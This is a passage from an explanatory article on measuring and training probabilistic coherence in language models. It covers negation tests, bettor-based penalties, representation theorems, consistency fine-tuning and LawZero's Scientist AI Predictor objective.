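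The 7B model's almost perfect median in the earlier measurements is misleading because its answers were so extreme. Dragonevskiy scored confidence on a scale from 0, for a probability of 0.5, to 1, for a probability of 0 or 1. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 or 0.95. Even before this training, the 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of statement, and the score that 90% of its answers exceeded ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the kind. A model that assigns only probabilities of 0 or 1 passes the negation test whenever it answers "yes" to a statement and "no" to its negation, or the reverse, even if both answers are wrong.

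Scale and training do not inevitably produce near certainty. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as a sensible forecaster would be. The difference was 0.34 to 0.48 on the same confidence scale. A bettor's penalty does not reward this behavior, because it does not penalize consistent overconfidence. The calibration term does reward it, but requires statements whose truth is known.

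### Penalties that cover every rule

Dragonevskiy's bettor exploited only pairs of answers. In August 2026, Andrews proposed penalties based on representation theorems, which state that behavior obeys certain rules if and only if some underlying objective or set of beliefs could explain it. De Finetti's theorem is one example, so a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee covers every rule of probability that applies to a model's answers. The penalty can be computed without knowing what happened. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and including all the answers, so that the model is also penalized for inconsistency between wordings.

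Andrews and Sarkar likewise suggest using their linear program as a training reward. The program scores a whole set of answers exactly, so the reward may vary less than one from a trained model. They also expect training to help if it leads a model to reason about related events before answering, since their model was most coherent when it answered all the questions together.

The other two penalties that Andrews discusses concern choices. One uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to test whether purchases at different prices could come from a single set of preferences. The other, based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. For example, suppose a model divides a budget between a contract that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who has more money. If the model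 buys more rain contracts when they cost 60 cents and dry ones cost 40 cents, its choice makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 0.6. If it buys more dry contracts when the prices are swapped, that choice makes sense only if the probability of rain is at most 0.4, so no single probability explains both choices.

This test could reveal incoherence without asking for a number, so it would avoid any bias toward round numbers or the word "yes". Andrews had found no one who had applied it to a language model. The wording of the prices and the problem description might still affect the model's response.

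Andrews reports no training experiments and stresses that coherence is not enough, because the beliefs that explain a model's answers could be terrible. Asking about many connected events rules out some strategies that ignore the prompt, but not all. In Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns, a model would be penalized for answering 50% to every event, but not for giving each of the four ranges 25% and adding these up for the wider ranges, whatever returns the prompt contained.

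### Training on consistency and on evidence

Andrews cites several studies in which training reduced incoherence. In one, *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. A model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. For example, if it gives option B a probability of 0.6, that could coherently rise to 0.7 after it answers B and fall to 0.45 after it answers something else, because the weighted average is still 0.6 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6). The probabilities nevertheless drifted during the early answers. According to Andrews, fine-tuning models to be consistent with their own later answers reduced this drift.

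Improving calibration does not replace such training. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of logical structure unchanged. Some adjustments cannot remove these violations. For example, if a model gives a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, a correction that shrinks every probability toward 0.5 but keeps their order will leave the conjunction's probability higher.

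LawZero, an AI safety organization, combines consistency with evidence in the training objective for its Scientist AI. *Latent Coherence* describes the system's central component as a Predictor, a model that estimates the probabilities of statements and does not pursue goals. The objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the data, such as whether a newspaper is careful or careless. Only the probabilities that follow from the model's starting assumptions and the evidence by Bayes' rule minimize this objective. By contrast, any coherent set of answers minimizes a bettor's penalty, including 50% for every statement and its negation. However, LawZero's guarantee applies to the best possible result, which training may not reach.

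The designers expect that the Predictor's direct answers may still be incoherent, so the Predictor can also calculate an answer by averaging over explanations, as in the expected-evidence rule. This makes the answer consistent with the probabilities used to calculate it, but those probabilities may be worse than the direct answer.

The models in *Latent Coherence* had no such training. When their two answers conflicted strongly, averaging over explanations would usually have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash and hurt Claude Haiku 5.5, as the earlier comparison showed. It would also have hurt DeepSeek V4-Pro on average, because the errors in its calculated answers came mainly from the probabilities it gave the explanations. LawZero's objective is meant to improve those probabilities.
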